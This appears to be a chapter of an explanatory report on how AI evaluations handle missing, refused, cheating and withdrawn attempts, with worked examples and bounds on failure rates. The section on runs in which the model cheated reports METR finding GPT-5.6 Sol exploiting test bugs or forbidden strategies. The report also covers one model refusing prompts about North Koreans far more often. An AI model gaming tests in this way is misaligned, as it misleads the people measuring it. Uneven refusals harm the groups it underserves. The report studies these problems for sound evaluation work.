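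### Rerunning interrupted attempts

Evaluators can rerun interrupted attempts instead of excluding them. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) did this when the test setup, not the agent, had decided the outcome of a run. The researchers repeated the same task with a clean account and replaced the old result with the new one.

Rerunning only the interrupted attempts restores full coverage, but it can leave most of the bias in place. Rodionov (2026) explains in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* that an agent that struggles with a task usually takes longer, so it has more time to run into a service interruption or a computer failure. Evaluators who rerun only the interrupted attempts therefore tend to replace difficult attempts with more typical ones.

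Suppose an agent attempts one task 1,000 times and would fail 200 times if no outages occurred. The failing attempts take longer, so outages interrupt 20% of them but only 5% of the successful ones. Excluding the interrupted attempts removes 40 failures and 40 successes. The remaining 920 attempts contain 160 failures, so the measured failure rate is 17.4% instead of 20%.

The evaluators now rerun the 80 interrupted attempts. If the outages have ended, about 16 of the reruns fail, compared with the 40 failures that the outages removed. The final rate is 176/1,000, or 17.6%, hardly an improvement even though coverage has risen from 92% to 100%. If the outages continue and the evaluators keep rerunning until every attempt finishes, the reruns have the same bias as the original results and the rate stays at 17.4%.

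Reruns help more when the bias comes from which tasks are missing. If outages mainly affected attempts at hard tasks, rerunning those attempts puts the hard tasks back into the average. Rerunning doesn't correct for the loss of the longer, less successful attempts at each task.

Rodionov's solution is to discard all the results from a block of tasks and rerun the whole block if a technical failure prevents even one attempt from finishing. He had already used this rule in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which tested agents on 25 puzzle games. A computer restarted before more than half of the games in one block had finished, so he discarded the completed games and reran the block.

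In the example above, rerunning all 1,000 attempts after the outages end gives the correct rate of 20%, because the evaluators no longer keep the quick attempts from the first run. The rule therefore works well after a one-off problem, such as a restart, but less well if interruptions continue. The evaluators then accept a block only when every attempt in it has finished, which is more likely for a block with many quick successes than for one with many long failures. If outages interrupt each attempt independently, accepting only finished blocks produces the same bias, on average, as replacing each interrupted attempt until one finishes.

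The rule also requires more rerunning as blocks get larger. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being interrupted, a block of 25 games has a 78% chance of finishing without an interruption, but a block of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks has only a 41% chance. In his later study, Rodionov had to replace one batch of mazes, three Terminal-Bench blocks and one block of puzzle games. In the Terminal-Bench and puzzle-game blocks, the fault occurred before the agent had taken any action on the affected tasks. Rerunning only those tasks would probably have caused little bias, but because of the rule he didn't have to judge each case.

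### Fixing the replacement rule in advance

Reruns also let evaluators choose the results they prefer. They might rerun a disappointing attempt because of a minor fault but keep a successful one that had the same fault. *ETA* (2026), a study of agents for physical tasks, requires researchers to set the exclusion rules and the main denominator before they see any results. If a fault may have affected one side of a paired comparison, the researchers exclude both sides.

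Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, show how such a rule works in practice. They tested whether an agent becomes more reliable if it is given short instructions when it is about to make a known kind of mistake. Their main experiment compared five conditions on 30 tasks, with two attempts per task in each condition. In the second round, usage limits on the model's service ended 125 of the 150 attempts before the model had a fair chance at the task.

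Before rerunning these attempts, the researchers decided to keep every fair original attempt and otherwise use the first fair rerun. Attempts that ran out of time counted as failures and did not qualify for a rerun. The rule stopped the researchers from running a task several times and choosing the best result. However, they settled the details only after the problem had arisen and the first round was complete.

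The rule also affected the conditions unevenly. In the condition with no added instructions, 25 of the 30 second-round results were originals, while in the other four conditions all 30 were reruns. Any change in the model's service between the original runs and the reruns could have affected the comparison. It is safer to compare the real instructions with generic ones inserted at the same moments, because almost all the second-round results in both conditions came from the first set of reruns. On the tasks the instructions were designed for, the agent succeeded 61% of the time with the real instructions and 36% with the generic ones.

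Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software they tested, so they had an interest in the result. They published a record of every candidate attempt and the choice they made, so others can check whether they followed the rule. Inspect keeps this kind of record automatically by saving the original errors in `error_retries` when it retries an attempt. Its documentation warns that retries can cause "distribution shift", a change in the mix of attempts that make up the result.

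### Attempts that run out of time or tokens

An attempt that reaches a time, step or token limit differs from a crash because the evaluators set the limit. If they want to know how often the agent succeeds within that limit, no data is missing. They can grade what the agent has produced and count the attempt as a failure if the work is incomplete. *ETA* follows this approach and reports attempts that reached a limit separately from other failures.

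The result is weaker evidence of what the agent could do with a larger budget. An agent that hasn't solved a task after 30 minutes might have solved it in 35, or never. Statisticians call this a right-censored observation. Similarly, when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study, the researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer.

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time, with the share reaching about 68% for some agent software. When they gave GPT 5.4 more time, a 20-point gap between two sets of agent software disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. The gaps under the original limit largely reflected how fast the agents worked. Speed matters to someone who needs an answer within the limit, but these gaps were a poor guide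 to which tasks the agents could solve.

In a safety test, a limit can hide failures that have not happened yet. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for this. Suppose that at each step an agent has a probability e of taking a harmful action and a probability s of completing the task safely. Either event ends the attempt. If these probabilities stay the same throughout, the share of attempts that end in a harmful action within K steps is:

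e/(e + s) × [1 − (1 − e − s)^K]

Bouke compares two agents with a limit of ten steps. The first, with e and s both at 1%, takes a harmful action in 9.2% of attempts, and the second, with both at 10%, does so in 44.6%. Without a limit, both would eventually take a harmful action in half of their attempts, so the first looks much safer only because of the limit. The formula also implies that 82% of the first agent's attempts are still running at the limit, compared with 11% of the second's. Evaluators who report this share make it clear that the 9.2% applies only to short attempts.

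This kind of analysis requires a limit that evaluators set beforehand and that does not depend on how the attempt is going. A limit on elapsed time can fail to meet this requirement if a slow model service uses up some of the time. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the service responded more slowly when it was busy, but did not measure the effect.

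Few safety evaluations give readers enough information to account for limits. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found that 79 did not separate attempts that ran out of budget from other failures. Ten did, ten did so partly, the question did not apply to two, and he could not determine the answer for one.

The figure of 79 is approximate. Bouke counted an evaluation as not making the distinction if its published account did not mention it, but some evaluators may have recorded the information without publishing it. A second reviewer checked a sample of 30 evaluations, and agreement on this and similar questions was only 73% to 77%. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original sources, but the other 52 were read only once.

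He also found that 90 of the evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its limit. An agent that knows it has only two steps left may behave differently from one that does not, so a failure rate measured under one limit may not apply under another.

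## Leaving out refusals, rule-breaking runs and faulty tasks

Besides losing some attempts by accident, evaluators may choose to exclude an attempt because the model refused, it broke the rules of the test, or the task turned out to be faulty. The formula for the bias from missing attempts still applies to these exclusions, but it involves less guesswork because evaluators can usually see what the model did. Whether that behaviour should count in the failure rate depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

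### Three rules for refusals

Evaluators can drop a refusal from the failure rate, count it as a failure or count it as a pass. Suppose all 60 missing attempts in the invented evaluation were refusals, and the grader made no mistakes on the other 940. Dropping the refusals gives a rate of 10%, counting them as failures gives 15.4%, and counting them as passes gives 9.4%.

In a capability test, an attempt fails if the model doesn't complete the task, so a refusal is a failure. The true failure rate is 15.4%. Dropping the refusals understates it by 5.4 percentage points, and counting them as passes understates it by 6.

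Refusals need different treatment if the evaluators want to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse. This matters for dangerous skills, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Counting refusals as failures then understates the model's ability unless it would have failed all those tasks anyway, and counting them as passes overstates it unless the model would have passed them all. Excluding them can do either, depending on whether the refused tasks were easier or harder for the model than the rest. Testing a version of the model that refuses less is better, if the developer can supply one.

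In a safety test, a refusal is a pass because the model did no harm. The true failure rate is therefore 9.4%, and dropping the refusals overstates it by 0.6 points. The error can be much larger for a model that refuses often. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and acts harmfully on 50 of the other 100, it does harm in 5% of attempts. Dropping the refusals gives 50%, which is how often the model does harm when it doesn't refuse, and counting them as failures gives 95%.

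Counting refusals as passes gives the correct rate of harm, but a model that refuses every request then gets a perfect score. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of scenarios for AI agents. In one scenario of each pair, the agent can do what the user asked without causing harm, so a refusal is needless. In the other, doing so would cause harm, so the agent should refuse, ask for confirmation or suggest something else. One scenario involves switching off the devices in a smart home, where some, such as the refrigerator and the security camera, should stay on.

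One study tested 20 models on 1,249 items. The most advanced models acted unsafely on 5.4% to 7.4% of the items that had a safe way to carry out the request, and on 26.8% to 40.0% of those that had none. These models rarely refused when a safe way existed, so blanket refusal does not explain the low rates. The main results leave out any response on which the judge models did not reach a majority, which could introduce a small bias if the judges disagreed mostly about borderline actions.

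A bias audit compares how a model treats different groups of people, so what matters is the difference between two rates. Suppose an audit uses 100 prompts about group A and 100 about group B. The model refuses 70 of the prompts about group A and 30 of those about group B. When it does answer, a fifth of its answers are biased, whichever group they concern. The three rules lead to three different conclusions:

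| Rule for refusals | Failure rate, group A | Failure rate, group B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 20% | 20% | Equal treatment |
| Count as failures (biased) | 76% | 44% | Group A treated worse |
| Count as passes (unbiased) | 6% | 14% | Group B treated worse |

Dropping the refusals hides that the model refuses prompts about group A far more often than prompts about group B. Counting them as passes reverses the result, because the refusals lower the rate of biased answers more for group A than for group B. Counting them as failures shows the unequal treatment, but it scores a polite refusal the same as an insult and greatly overstates how often the model writes something biased.

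### What happened when a bias audit put its refusals back

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit with and without the refusals. The prompts described American or North Korean people who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. The first set asked models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person or working with them. The second asked what should be done, for example about the person's application for housing assistance. Each set had 60 prompts in two wordings, and three small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) responded to all of them, producing 360 responses per set.

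The researchers used a simple program to find refusals. It looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and for responses shorter than 50 characters. They checked all 67 matches in the first set by hand and confirmed 63 as refusals. The second set had 91. All 154 came from Llama 3.1, which refused prompts about North Koreans much more often:

| Set of prompts | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
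|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about a situation | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Action to take | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

In the second set, the program at first missed 20 of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts because Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the program searched only for a straight one. Before the researchers fixed this, the program found 71 refusals and a ratio of only 1.15, which nearly hid the difference. An audit that used the uncorrected program to drop refusals would have treated the 20 missed refusals as ordinary answers.

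The researchers then measured bias with seven instruments. Two were word lists, Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, which score a response by the listed words it contains. The third, toxic-bert, is a program trained to recognise toxic comments. The other four were judge models that decided whether a response was biased. For each instrument, the researchers divided the result for North Korean prompts by the result for American ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the instrument found more bias in the responses about North Koreans. They calculated the ratio first without the refusals and then with them:

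| Instrument | First set, without refusals | First set, with refusals | Second set, without refusals | Second set, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | – | – |

(The Mistral judge flagged nothing in the second set, so it has no ratio there.)

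Putting the refusals back lowered the ratio for Bias-Lexicon and for the Llama and Mistral judges, so the model appeared to treat North Koreans better when the audit counted its refusals to deal with them. Three other instruments were of little use, because the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind and toxic-bert flagged no refusals.

The ratio falls mostly because adding the refusals enlarges the North Korean group more than the American one. In the first set, 137 responses about North Koreans and 160 about Americans were not refusals, and adding the refusals brings both groups to 180. If an instrument finds no bias in any refusal, this multiplies the ratio by 137/160, or 0.86. For the Llama judge, this predicts a fall from 2.38 to about 2.04, close to the 2.03 that the researchers measured.

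HurtLex is the only instrument whose ratio rose, and the rise was accidental. Its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of offensive words, so every refusal scored as offensive. Removing "can" from the list lowered the ratios with refusals included to 0.77 and 0.97.

A better judge model would probably not solve the problem, because a judge evaluates one response at a time and a single polite refusal is not evidence of bias. The bias lies in the difference between the groups' refusal rates. The Llama judge described refusal itself as unequal service in 10 of the 154 cases, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans and could not compare the two groups.

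Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report both how often the model refuses prompts about each group and how biased its answers are. They would also record a third kind of response, in which the model says it is an AI and then answers. In the first set, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans began this way, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. Counting these answers as refusals would have made the gap in refusal rates between the groups look smaller.

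The study shows that dropping refusals can hide unequal treatment, but not how often this happens. Only one of the three models refused anything, and all three were far smaller than the leading commercial models. The prompts were designed to bring out bias, so the refusal rates don't apply to everyday use. Llama may also have refused some prompts because of sanctions on North Korea rather than because of prejudice. The researchers suggest repeating the test with groups to which sanctions don't apply.

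Exclusions can also remove whole models. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five question formats to ask eight models about outcomes such as being shut down. The share of usable answers depended partly on the format, ranging from 71.9% when models were asked to trade one outcome against another to 92.3% when intensity was described in words. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main statistical method, which needs a complete set of results from every model. Hung left them out, so the main findings describe only the other five. This happened even though all eight models had passed a check for excessive refusals before the study began.

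### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can also get a correct result in a way the test does not allow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to count such runs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

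METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

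| How cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The success rate is always lowest when cheating counts as failure, higher when evaluators drop the runs with cheating, and highest when cheating counts as success. Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% under the first rule, 50% under the second and 70% under the third.

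If cheating counts as failure, the success rate measures how often the model does the task as instructed, which is useful to someone who wants the model to follow the rules. This rate may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. It can also overstate ability if some cheating goes undetected, since those runs still count as successes.

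If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate reflects both its skill at the tasks and its skill at finding faults in the tests. Skill at finding those faults may be of no use in real work, and including it is likely to overstate how well the model can do the tasks.

Dropping the cheating runs is a neutral compromise only if the model would have succeeded in those runs as often as in the rest. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would probably have failed most of the dropped runs. Dropping them also leaves no data for any task on which the model cheated every time, as happened on several of METR's long tasks.

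The long tasks are the most informative for estimating a capable model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Finding that length requires tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and a capable model solves almost all the short ones. Without the long tasks, evaluators have to extend a trend from shorter ones, and a small change in the trend changes the estimate greatly. With the runs dropped, the top of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. That is almost 900 times the bottom, compared with only eight times under METR's usual rule.

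METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not lead METR to change its conclusions.

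Evaluators could report cheating the way Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, by giving the share of runs in which the model cheated alongside its success rate in the other runs. They would also need to explain the cheating rate, because METR believes it depends partly on how evaluators word the task and the agent's instructions.

### Tasks withdrawn from a benchmark

When evaluators withdraw a task, they remove every system's attempts at it. This keeps the number of tasks the same across systems, but it may affect some systems more than others.

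Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark for technical tasks, removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. The maintainers removed two tasks because the newest models always solved them, two because models refused them, two because solutions were publicly available, and two because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

Some of these removals raise the failure rate and others lower it. Removing tasks that every model solves raises it, because the same number of failures is divided by fewer tasks. Removing tasks with public solutions also raises it if models had been passing them by finding or remembering the solution. Removing refused tasks lowers the failure rate of any model that refused them, if refusals had been counted as failures. The effect of removing a faulty task depends on whether the fault made it too hard or too easy.

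Suppose two agents each fail 30 of 100 tasks. Two of the first agent's failures are refusals, and the second agent solves those two tasks. If the maintainers withdraw both tasks, the first agent's failure rate falls to 28/98, or 28.6%, and the second's rises to 30/98, or 30.6%, which puts the agent that refuses ahead by about two percentage points.

Removing refused tasks can still be reasonable. A task that most models refuse is of little use for measuring their technical skill, and a refusal may be the right response. But the new rate describes only tasks that models will attempt. The maintainers also report that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and responses that exceeded the output limit, so they still have to decide how to count refusals on the tasks they kept.

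Developers sometimes withdraw tasks only from their own tests. In an early example, OpenAI reported results for o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and it used the same number for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a score of 74.9% and lists the 23 omitted problems, explaining that their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". If so, OpenAI could not have graded the model fairly on them, since even a correct answer might have failed.

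A score of 74.9% on 477 problems means GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing problems, and 76.1% if it had solved them all. The published failure rate is 25.1%, and the rate on the full set could be anywhere from 23.9% to 28.5%.

The range mattered because a competitor's score was close. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% on all 500 problems and noted that OpenAI's scores used only 477. GPT-5's published lead was 0.4 points. It would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing problems, or about 70%, to keep any lead on the full set. That is slightly below its success rate on the others, so it might well have kept its lead, but the published results aren't enough to tell. The comparison with o3, which scored 69.1%, is safer because OpenAI left out the same problems for both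 models.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its own systems, and that this practice has been fairly common among developers. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it fixed the rest. Leaving out 16 problems could in theory change a score by up to 3.2 points, but a change that large is unlikely. When Epoch checked the effect on GPT-5 mini's public leaderboard score, it changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models in that leaderboard's runs had also solved 11 of the 16 problems at least once, so most of them can be solved.

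This evidence doesn't apply exactly to GPT-5, because OpenAI left out more problems and tested a different model. But it suggests that 71.5% is best read as a lower limit, not a corrected score. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that this was partly because some of its tests could reject correct solutions.

### Results that nobody publishes

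A developer can also leave out an entire evaluation by not publishing its result. If it tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will usually overstate the model's ability, even if the grader judged every attempt correctly.

Suppose a developer runs the invented evaluation on ten equally good versions of a model, each with a long-run failure rate of 10%. With 940 scored attempts per version, the standard error of each result is 0.98 percentage points. The lowest of the ten results will be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will see a failure rate of about 8.5% instead of 10%.

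Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this kind of selection has distorted Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking of AI models. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The organisers calculate each model's score from these votes and the strength of its opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than its opponent should win about 64% of the votes between them.

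The researchers found that some companies could test unreleased versions of their models on the site under false names and did not have to publish the results. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed in the paper that they worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the ranking.

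In one test, two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena's *Our response* disputes much of this. The organisers point out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is consistent with chance. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the better of two identical copies benefits from chance, and the benefit grows with the number of copies.

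The disagreement is mainly about the size of the gain. The paper's summary of results puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while its main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the paper's simulation drew scores at random from a bell curve, and that the width chosen for the curve determined the result. The published paper describes a simulation based on individual votes, so this objection may apply to an earlier version of the paper.

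The dispute is partly about what counts as bias. If versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is a real improvement, and Arena considers helping developers find it part of a benchmark's job. Only the part of the gain due to chance is an error. The margins of error in the test with identical copies imply a standard error of about 10 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average. This is more than Arena's figure, which assumes more votes per version, but much less than 100 points.

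Arena also argues that the bias disappears over time because visitors keep voting on the released model. New votes are not subject to the original selection, so they bring the score back towards its true value. The correction is slower if the old votes still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and receives 2,000 more, and all 5,000 count equally, about 60% of the original bias remains. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

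Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), includes neither measure. Developers can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing is complete. Arena does label the score of a model tested before its release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

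New votes can correct the published score but do not reveal the unpublished ones. Arena's first reply emphasised that it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well a company was doing at building useful models.

The published score is also of little use if it belongs to a different model from the one people can download. After the release of Llama 4, Arena announced that the version Meta had tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version to the site so that it could be scored separately. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little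 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

Readers could detect some of this selection if independent evaluators repeated the tests, but usually only one organisation publishes a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one organisation had reported a score.

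## Bounding the failure rate when attempts are missing

Evaluators who don't know how the missing attempts would have turned out can still calculate the lowest and highest failure rates consistent with their results, which statisticians call worst-case bounds. The calculation needs only the numbers of planned, scored and failed attempts, and the bounds hold whatever the reason attempts are missing. Grader error would widen the bounds, so we again assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

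### The lowest and highest possible rates

The economist Charles Manski has developed the theory of these bounds since 1989 and explains it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). He starts from the weighted average introduced earlier:

true rate = (1 − m) × S + m × M

Evaluators know m and S but not M, the failure rate of the missing attempts, which must lie between 0% and 100%. Setting M to each extreme gives the bounds:

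(1 − m) × S ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − m) × S + m

In the invented evaluation, the lower bound is 9.4%, if all 60 missing attempts are counted as successes, and the upper bound is 15.4%, if they are all counted as failures. The 6-percentage-point gap between the bounds equals the share of attempts that are missing.

The published 10% is close to the lower bound because few of the scored attempts failed. The true rate can be at most 0.6 percentage points lower, but up to 5.4 percentage points higher.

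Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show that narrowing these bounds requires further information or assumptions. Their paper also covers scores with more than two values. If a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 and 6% of the scores are missing, the upper and lower bounds on the average score differ by 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 points.

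### Sampling error around the bounds

Running more attempts doesn't bring the bounds closer together, because some of the new attempts go missing too. In an evaluation ten times larger with the same proportions, the bounds are still 9.4% and 15.4%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, treats this kind of uncertainty as fundamentally different from that of a small sample.

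The bounds need no margin of error if evaluators only want to know how many of these 1,000 planned attempts failed. If they want the system's long-run failure rate, they also have to allow for sampling error, which they can do by calculating a 95% interval for each bound and using the outer ends. The standard error is 0.92 points for the lower bound and 1.14 for the upper, so the combined interval runs from 7.6% to 17.6%. With ten times as many attempts, it shrinks to between 8.8% and 16.1%, but it can never become narrower than the gap between the bounds. As before, repeated attempts at the same task would widen the interval.

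### Scores that combine several attempts

Some benchmarks give credit only if a model gets several related answers right. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when they have enough information to act. In one task, a group is choosing an apartment and one resident's preference is unknown. The model should ask about it only if the answer would change the choice. The tasks come in sets of six, and each set is made up of three pairs.

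The researchers gave 8,640 tasks to GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, and 185 of its answers hit the token limit before they were complete. They calculated its success rate under three rules:

| What has to be right | Cut-off answers count as wrong | Cut-off answers count as right | Incomplete items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 83.46% | 85.60% | 85.29% |
| Both answers in a pair | 70.12% | 73.45% | 72.95% |
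| All six answers in a group | 34.86% | 36.53% | 38.73% |

For single answers, the bounds are 2.14 percentage points apart, which is the share of answers that are missing. For groups of six, leaving out the incomplete groups gives a score of 38.73%, which is higher than the model could have scored even if every cut-off answer had been right.

This happens because an incomplete group can already contain a wrong answer. Of the 144 incomplete groups, 120 had at least one wrong answer, so those 120 would have failed whatever the missing answers were. Leaving out all 144 discards these known failures. Evaluators who use this kind of score should keep every group whose result is already certain and apply the bounds only to the rest.

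### Comparing two systems

Suppose evaluators run a second system, B, on the same 1,000 planned attempts and also lose 60. B fails 122 of its 940 scored attempts, or 13%, so the first system, A, appears 3 points better. B's true rate is between 12.2% and 18.2%.

If all of A's missing attempts would have failed and all of B's would have succeeded, A's failure rate is 15.4% and B's is 12.2%, so B is better by 3.2 points. In the opposite case, A is better by 8.8 points. The bounds on the difference are 12 points apart, which is the sum of the two missing shares. The results alone therefore don't establish which system is better. To rule out a reversal, B would need over 60 more failures than A among the scored attempts, a reported gap of about 6.4 points. In randomised trials, such bounds are often called Horowitz–Manski bounds.

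Many evaluators avoid bounds by counting every missing attempt as a failure. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests how well models find hidden patterns in tables, marks evaluation errors and empty answers as incorrect. This rule is conservative for a single system's score on a capability test, but in a comparison it can favour the system with fewer missing attempts.

Suppose system C loses 100 of 1,000 attempts and fails 90 of the other 900, while system D loses 10 and fails 149 of the other 990. Counting missing attempts as failures gives C a failure rate of 19% and D a rate of 15.9%, so D looks better. If each system's missing attempts would have failed as often as its scored ones, the rates are 10% and 15%, and C is clearly better. A conservative test of the claim that D is better would count D's missing attempts as failures and C's as successes. D would then have a rate of 15.9% against C's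 9%, so the results don't support the claim.

### Assuming that missing attempts resemble scored ones

Evaluators can narrow the bounds by making assumptions about the missing attempts. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make the results more precise but less believable, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He recommends starting with no assumptions and adding them one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the bounds.

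Evaluators often assume that missing attempts would have failed as often as scored attempts at the same task. Under this assumption, they can use reweighting, which weights each task's failure rate by its number of planned attempts, as in the earlier example of short and long tasks.

Suppose the invented evaluation has 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and all 60 missing attempts were on ten hard tasks. The agent failed 20 of the 40 scored attempts on these tasks and 74 of the 900 attempts on the others. If half of the missing attempts would also have failed, there would be 30 more failures, and the overall failure rate would be 124/1,000, or 12.4%.

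Imputation uses the same assumption to fill in a verdict for each missing attempt. In this example, a program would mark each one as a failure with 50% probability, repeat this many times, and average the resulting failure rates, which again gives about 12.4%. The variation between repetitions helps show how uncertain the estimate is. Filling in the verdicts only once and treating them as real results would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

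Both methods need some scored attempts at each task. If every attempt at a task is missing, evaluators have to estimate its failure rate from similar tasks or go back to its worst-case bounds.

The main objection to assuming that data are missing at random is that the results can't confirm it. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment, yet *Estimating Treatment Effects with Missings Not At Random in the Estimand Framework* (2025) notes that modern methods for missing data generally start from it. One reason to doubt the assumption in AI evaluations is that longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted.

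The assumption is also easy to make without good reason. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates gaps in tables of model responses, and lists both rate limits and safety refusals as causes of gaps that occur completely at random. That may be true of rate limits, but refusals depend on the content of the task. The paper also simulates the harder case in which only wrong answers go missing.

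### Using the records of missing attempts

A crashed attempt often leaves a partial record of what the agent did. Chen and colleagues developed a way to use such records without assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They studied customer-service conversations, some of which the customer hadn't rated, and used language models to assess them. They assume that, among customers who would give the same rating, the model's assessment doesn't depend on whether the customer left one, but they don't require the assessment to be accurate.

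Suppose a judge model reads the records and flags 80% of the scored failures, 20% of the scored successes, and 33 of the 60 missing attempts. If it flags missing failures and successes at the same rates as scored ones, about 35 of the missing attempts would have failed, since 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 25 = 33. The overall failure rate would then be 129/1,000, or 12.9%.

In tests that combined real conversations with simulated gaps, the method narrowed the bounds by about 89%. It may work less well for crashed attempts. A customer-service conversation is complete even if the rating is missing, but the record of a crashed attempt stops early. The judge model might flag fewer failures in short records because they contain less of the attempt, which would break the assumption. Evaluators could reduce this problem by cutting the records of scored attempts at similar points before giving them to the judge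 model.

### Assuming a direction

A weaker assumption is that the missing attempts failed at least as often as the scored ones. Statisticians call such an assumption about direction monotonicity. In the invented evaluation, this assumption raises the lower bound from 9.4% to 10% and leaves the upper bound at 15.4%. If evaluators apply it separately to each task, the lower bound rises to 12.4% because of the ten hard tasks.

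Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment offers some support for this on a capability test, since most attempts that crashed under tight memory limits seemed likely to fail anyway. But the opposite can happen if the agent gives up early on tasks it can't solve, because interruptions then mainly hit attempts that would have succeeded.

When failures are rare, assuming that missing attempts fail at least as often as scored ones narrows the bounds only slightly. Assuming instead that they fail no more often would narrow the bounds to between 9.4% and 10%. The second assumption deserves more scrutiny because it narrows the bounds much more, and toward the lower failure rates that most developers would prefer.

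Economists use assumptions about direction in a similar way. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) starts with worst-case bounds on a policy's benefit, then tightens them by assuming monotonicity.

### Combining results from different places

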